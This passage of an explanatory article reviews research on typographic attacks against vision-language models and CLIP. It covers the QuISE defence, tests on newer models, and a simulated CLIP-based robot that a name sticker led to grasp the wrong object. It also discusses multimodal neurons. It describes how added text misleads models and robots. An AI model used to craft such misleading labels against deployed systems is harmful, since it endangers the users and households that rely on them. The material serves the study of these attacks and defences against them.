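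To find out what makes text misleading, Lu and colleagues altered only the added text in 600 attacked pictures, 200 from each set. Averaged over two models, accuracy was 57.1% with the original text and 88.9% without it. Changing how the text looked, for example by blurring it slightly, rotating it or using another font, raised accuracy to 64.6%. Changing or removing the text's meaning, for example by replacing it with meaningless letters, raised accuracy to 86.6%. Scrambling colour words had a similar effect on CLIP, which suggests that text misleads both kinds of model mainly through its meaning.

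The text's meaning also has to fit the question. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues replaced the misleading text with words that either could or could not answer the question. A colour name, for instance, could answer a question about the colour of a cloth. Words that could not answer the question did little harm, whether or not they matched something in the picture. In CLIP, the list of classes plays a similar role to the question.

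In this experiment, the models had no answer options and had to answer in their own words. Replacing the misleading text with irrelevant words raised accuracy by 8.4 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 6.0 for LLaVA-OneVision, nearly to the level without any attack. So misleading text still causes errors when the wrong answer isn't listed as an option, but it caused fairly few on these pictures (from the sticky notes and SceneTAP).

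QuISE, the defence that Lu and colleagues built on these findings, works without access to the inside of the model:

1. The model and a separate text detector find the text in the picture, and the model picks out any text that might affect its answer.
2. A program makes two copies of the picture and replaces that text with a different irrelevant word in each.
3. The model answers the question for both copies. If the two answers agree, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the model's answer to the original picture.

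Lu and colleagues report that, depending on the model, QuISE corrected the answers to 67.9% to 75.0% of the questions that the model got right without the added text and wrong with it. Where the model was right despite the added text, QuISE made 0.5% to 1.1% of the answers wrong. A prompt that told the models to look for suspicious text first corrected only 19% to 29% of the answers that the text had changed from right to wrong, and made up to 13% of the right answers wrong.

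The low harm rate covers only attacked pictures, in which the added text is never needed for the right answer. Lu and colleagues also tested QuISE on ordinary pictures with questions that require reading, and Qwen2.5-VL kept only about 80% of its original score. With a single altered copy instead of two, it kept 40%, so requiring two matching answers prevents much of the damage. On pictures where the answer didn't depend on text, QuISE didn't turn any correct answer into a wrong one in 9,006 attempts.

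The commercial models in these tests all date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, but on a different problem. Each of their 300 pictures overlays two texts, one in sharp outlines and one in soft shading. People read the shaded text correctly in 96.3% of cases, while no model exceeded 1%. When the researchers shrank the pictures until the outlines disappeared, the models read the shaded text almost perfectly. This shows that one text can hide another from current models, but not whether a written label can still make them misidentify an object. No known published test has examined that on the leading models of late 2026.

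### A robot that picked up the label

Some robots use CLIP to find the object a person asks for. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) studies how a written label affects such a robot in a simulated home. The robot has to find an object, pick it up, carry it to another place and put it down. Iranmanesh and Liu put a sticker with the object's name on a surface along the route, closer to where the robot starts than the object is.

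Iranmanesh and Liu started from a robot, HomeRobot, that was not vulnerable because its object detector does not compare pictures with text as CLIP does. They therefore added CLIP and let it override the detector. The detector still outlined each object, but CLIP compared the outlined part of the picture with the name of the requested object. If the best match had a cosine similarity above 0.28, the robot treated it as its target and recorded it on an internal map. In trial runs without stickers, the right objects scored between 0.28 and 0.30 and the others between 0.17 and 0.25. The stickers scored about as high as the right objects, so any threshold that excluded them would also have excluded the real targets.

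HomeRobot often fails even without an attack. It completed 10 of 1,199 tasks, and in another 49 it failed only at the last step, putting the object down. Iranmanesh and Liu tested the sticker on only these 59 tasks, so that they could attribute any change to it. With the sticker present, the robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of them (67.8%). In 7 of the 10 tasks it had previously completed, it also delivered the wrong thing to the destination. In the 19 unsuccessful attacks, the sticker never reached the threshold, apparently because the robot saw it from a bad angle or something partly hid it.

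In 37 of the 40 successful attacks, the robot picked up the sticker itself. This is closer to a reading test than to the labelled apple, because the word did not have to outweigh an object in the same picture. In the other three cases, which are more like the apple, the sticker was partly visible behind a knife. CLIP matched the outlined area to the requested object because of the word in the background, so the robot picked up the knife.

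The internal map made these errors worse because once CLIP had identified the sticker as the target, the robot did not check again before picking it up. Sometimes it explored for several seconds before returning to the recorded position. Iranmanesh and Liu suggest running the classifier again just before the robot grasps an object, or requiring views from several angles before it records one. The study shows what could happen to a robot that relies on CLIP in this way, but the 67.8% applies to a system the researchers had deliberately made vulnerable. They also fooled EmbCLIP, an existing CLIP-based navigation system, but did not report how often.

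### Whether the claimed limit can still be tested

None of these results contradicts the claim that typographic attacks work only on models with multimodal neurons. All 99 image-text models in the sticky-note test learned from pictures and captions, as CLIP did, so any of them could have such neurons.

Vision-language models make it harder to say what would count as a counterexample. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) studied a system that combined GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, with BEIT, an image network trained only on pictures. A single linear layer, trained on captioned pictures, converted BEIT's output into input for GPT-J, and the combined system could describe photographs.

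Schwettmann and colleagues found neurons inside GPT-J that respond to particular things in a picture and make related words more likely in the caption. One responds to horses and makes words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies" more likely. To test whether such neurons affect captions, the researchers ranked neurons by their estimated contribution to a word in the caption and switched off the top 6,400, about 1.4% of the neurons of this type in GPT-J. The word's probability fell by 80% on average. Switching off 6,400 random neurons in the same layers had almost no effect. This kind of experiment is missing for RN50x4, although the GPT-J experiment used ordinary photographs without misleading labels.

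These neurons are multimodal in a slightly different sense from the ones from 2021. The Spider-Man neuron is in an image network and responds to a picture of the word "spider". The horse neuron is in a language model and connects a picture of a horse with the word "horses" in the model's output. Schwettmann and colleagues did not test whether it also responds to a photograph of the written word "horse".

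If both kinds count, the 2021 claim is almost impossible to refute with a vision-language model, because any model that can name what it sees must turn pictures into words somewhere, and researchers could probably find neurons that contribute to this. If only the original kind counts, the claim can be tested but may well be false. A vision-language model could represent the letters and the object separately in its image encoder and combine them only in the language model. A label could then mislead it even if no neuron in the image encoder responded to both a thing and its name.

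The combination of BEIT and GPT-J would be a good place to look for such a case, because BEIT never learned to connect pictures with language. A researcher could first check whether the system can read single words, then search BEIT for multimodal neurons, and then write wrong names on photographs. If the system can't read, the experiment wouldn't test the limit.

For CLIP itself, the models that Westerhoff and colleagues tested offer a simpler opportunity. Thirteen of the 99 lost almost no accuracy to the handwritten notes. All of them had relatively little training, and their accuracy on the blank notes was also lower, between 73% and 91%. Without these models, the average loss for the rest is about 30 percentage points instead of 26. The DataComp project released several models with the same network design but different amounts of training:

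| Image network | Training examples seen | Blank note | Handwritten word |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 128 million | 89.8% | 90.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | 13 billion | 98.9% | 79.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 1 billion | 98.2% | 80.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 13 billion | 99.1% | 68.4% |

After training on 128 million examples, ViT-B/32 recognised most of the objects, and the writing did not reduce its accuracy. After 13 billion, it recognised almost all of them, but the writing lowered its accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points. ViT-B/16 shows the same trend between 1 billion and 13 billion examples. The models seem to learn to recognise objects before they learn enough about writing for it to mislead them.

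Researchers could search both versions of ViT-B/32 for multimodal neurons without knowing which one the notes mislead. Finding none in the misled version would cast doubt on the 2021 claim, while finding them only in that version would support it. Researchers would also need to measure how well each version reads single words, because reading ability probably develops over the same period. The most informative model would be one from partway through training that reads well but has no multimodal neurons yet, if such a stage exists.
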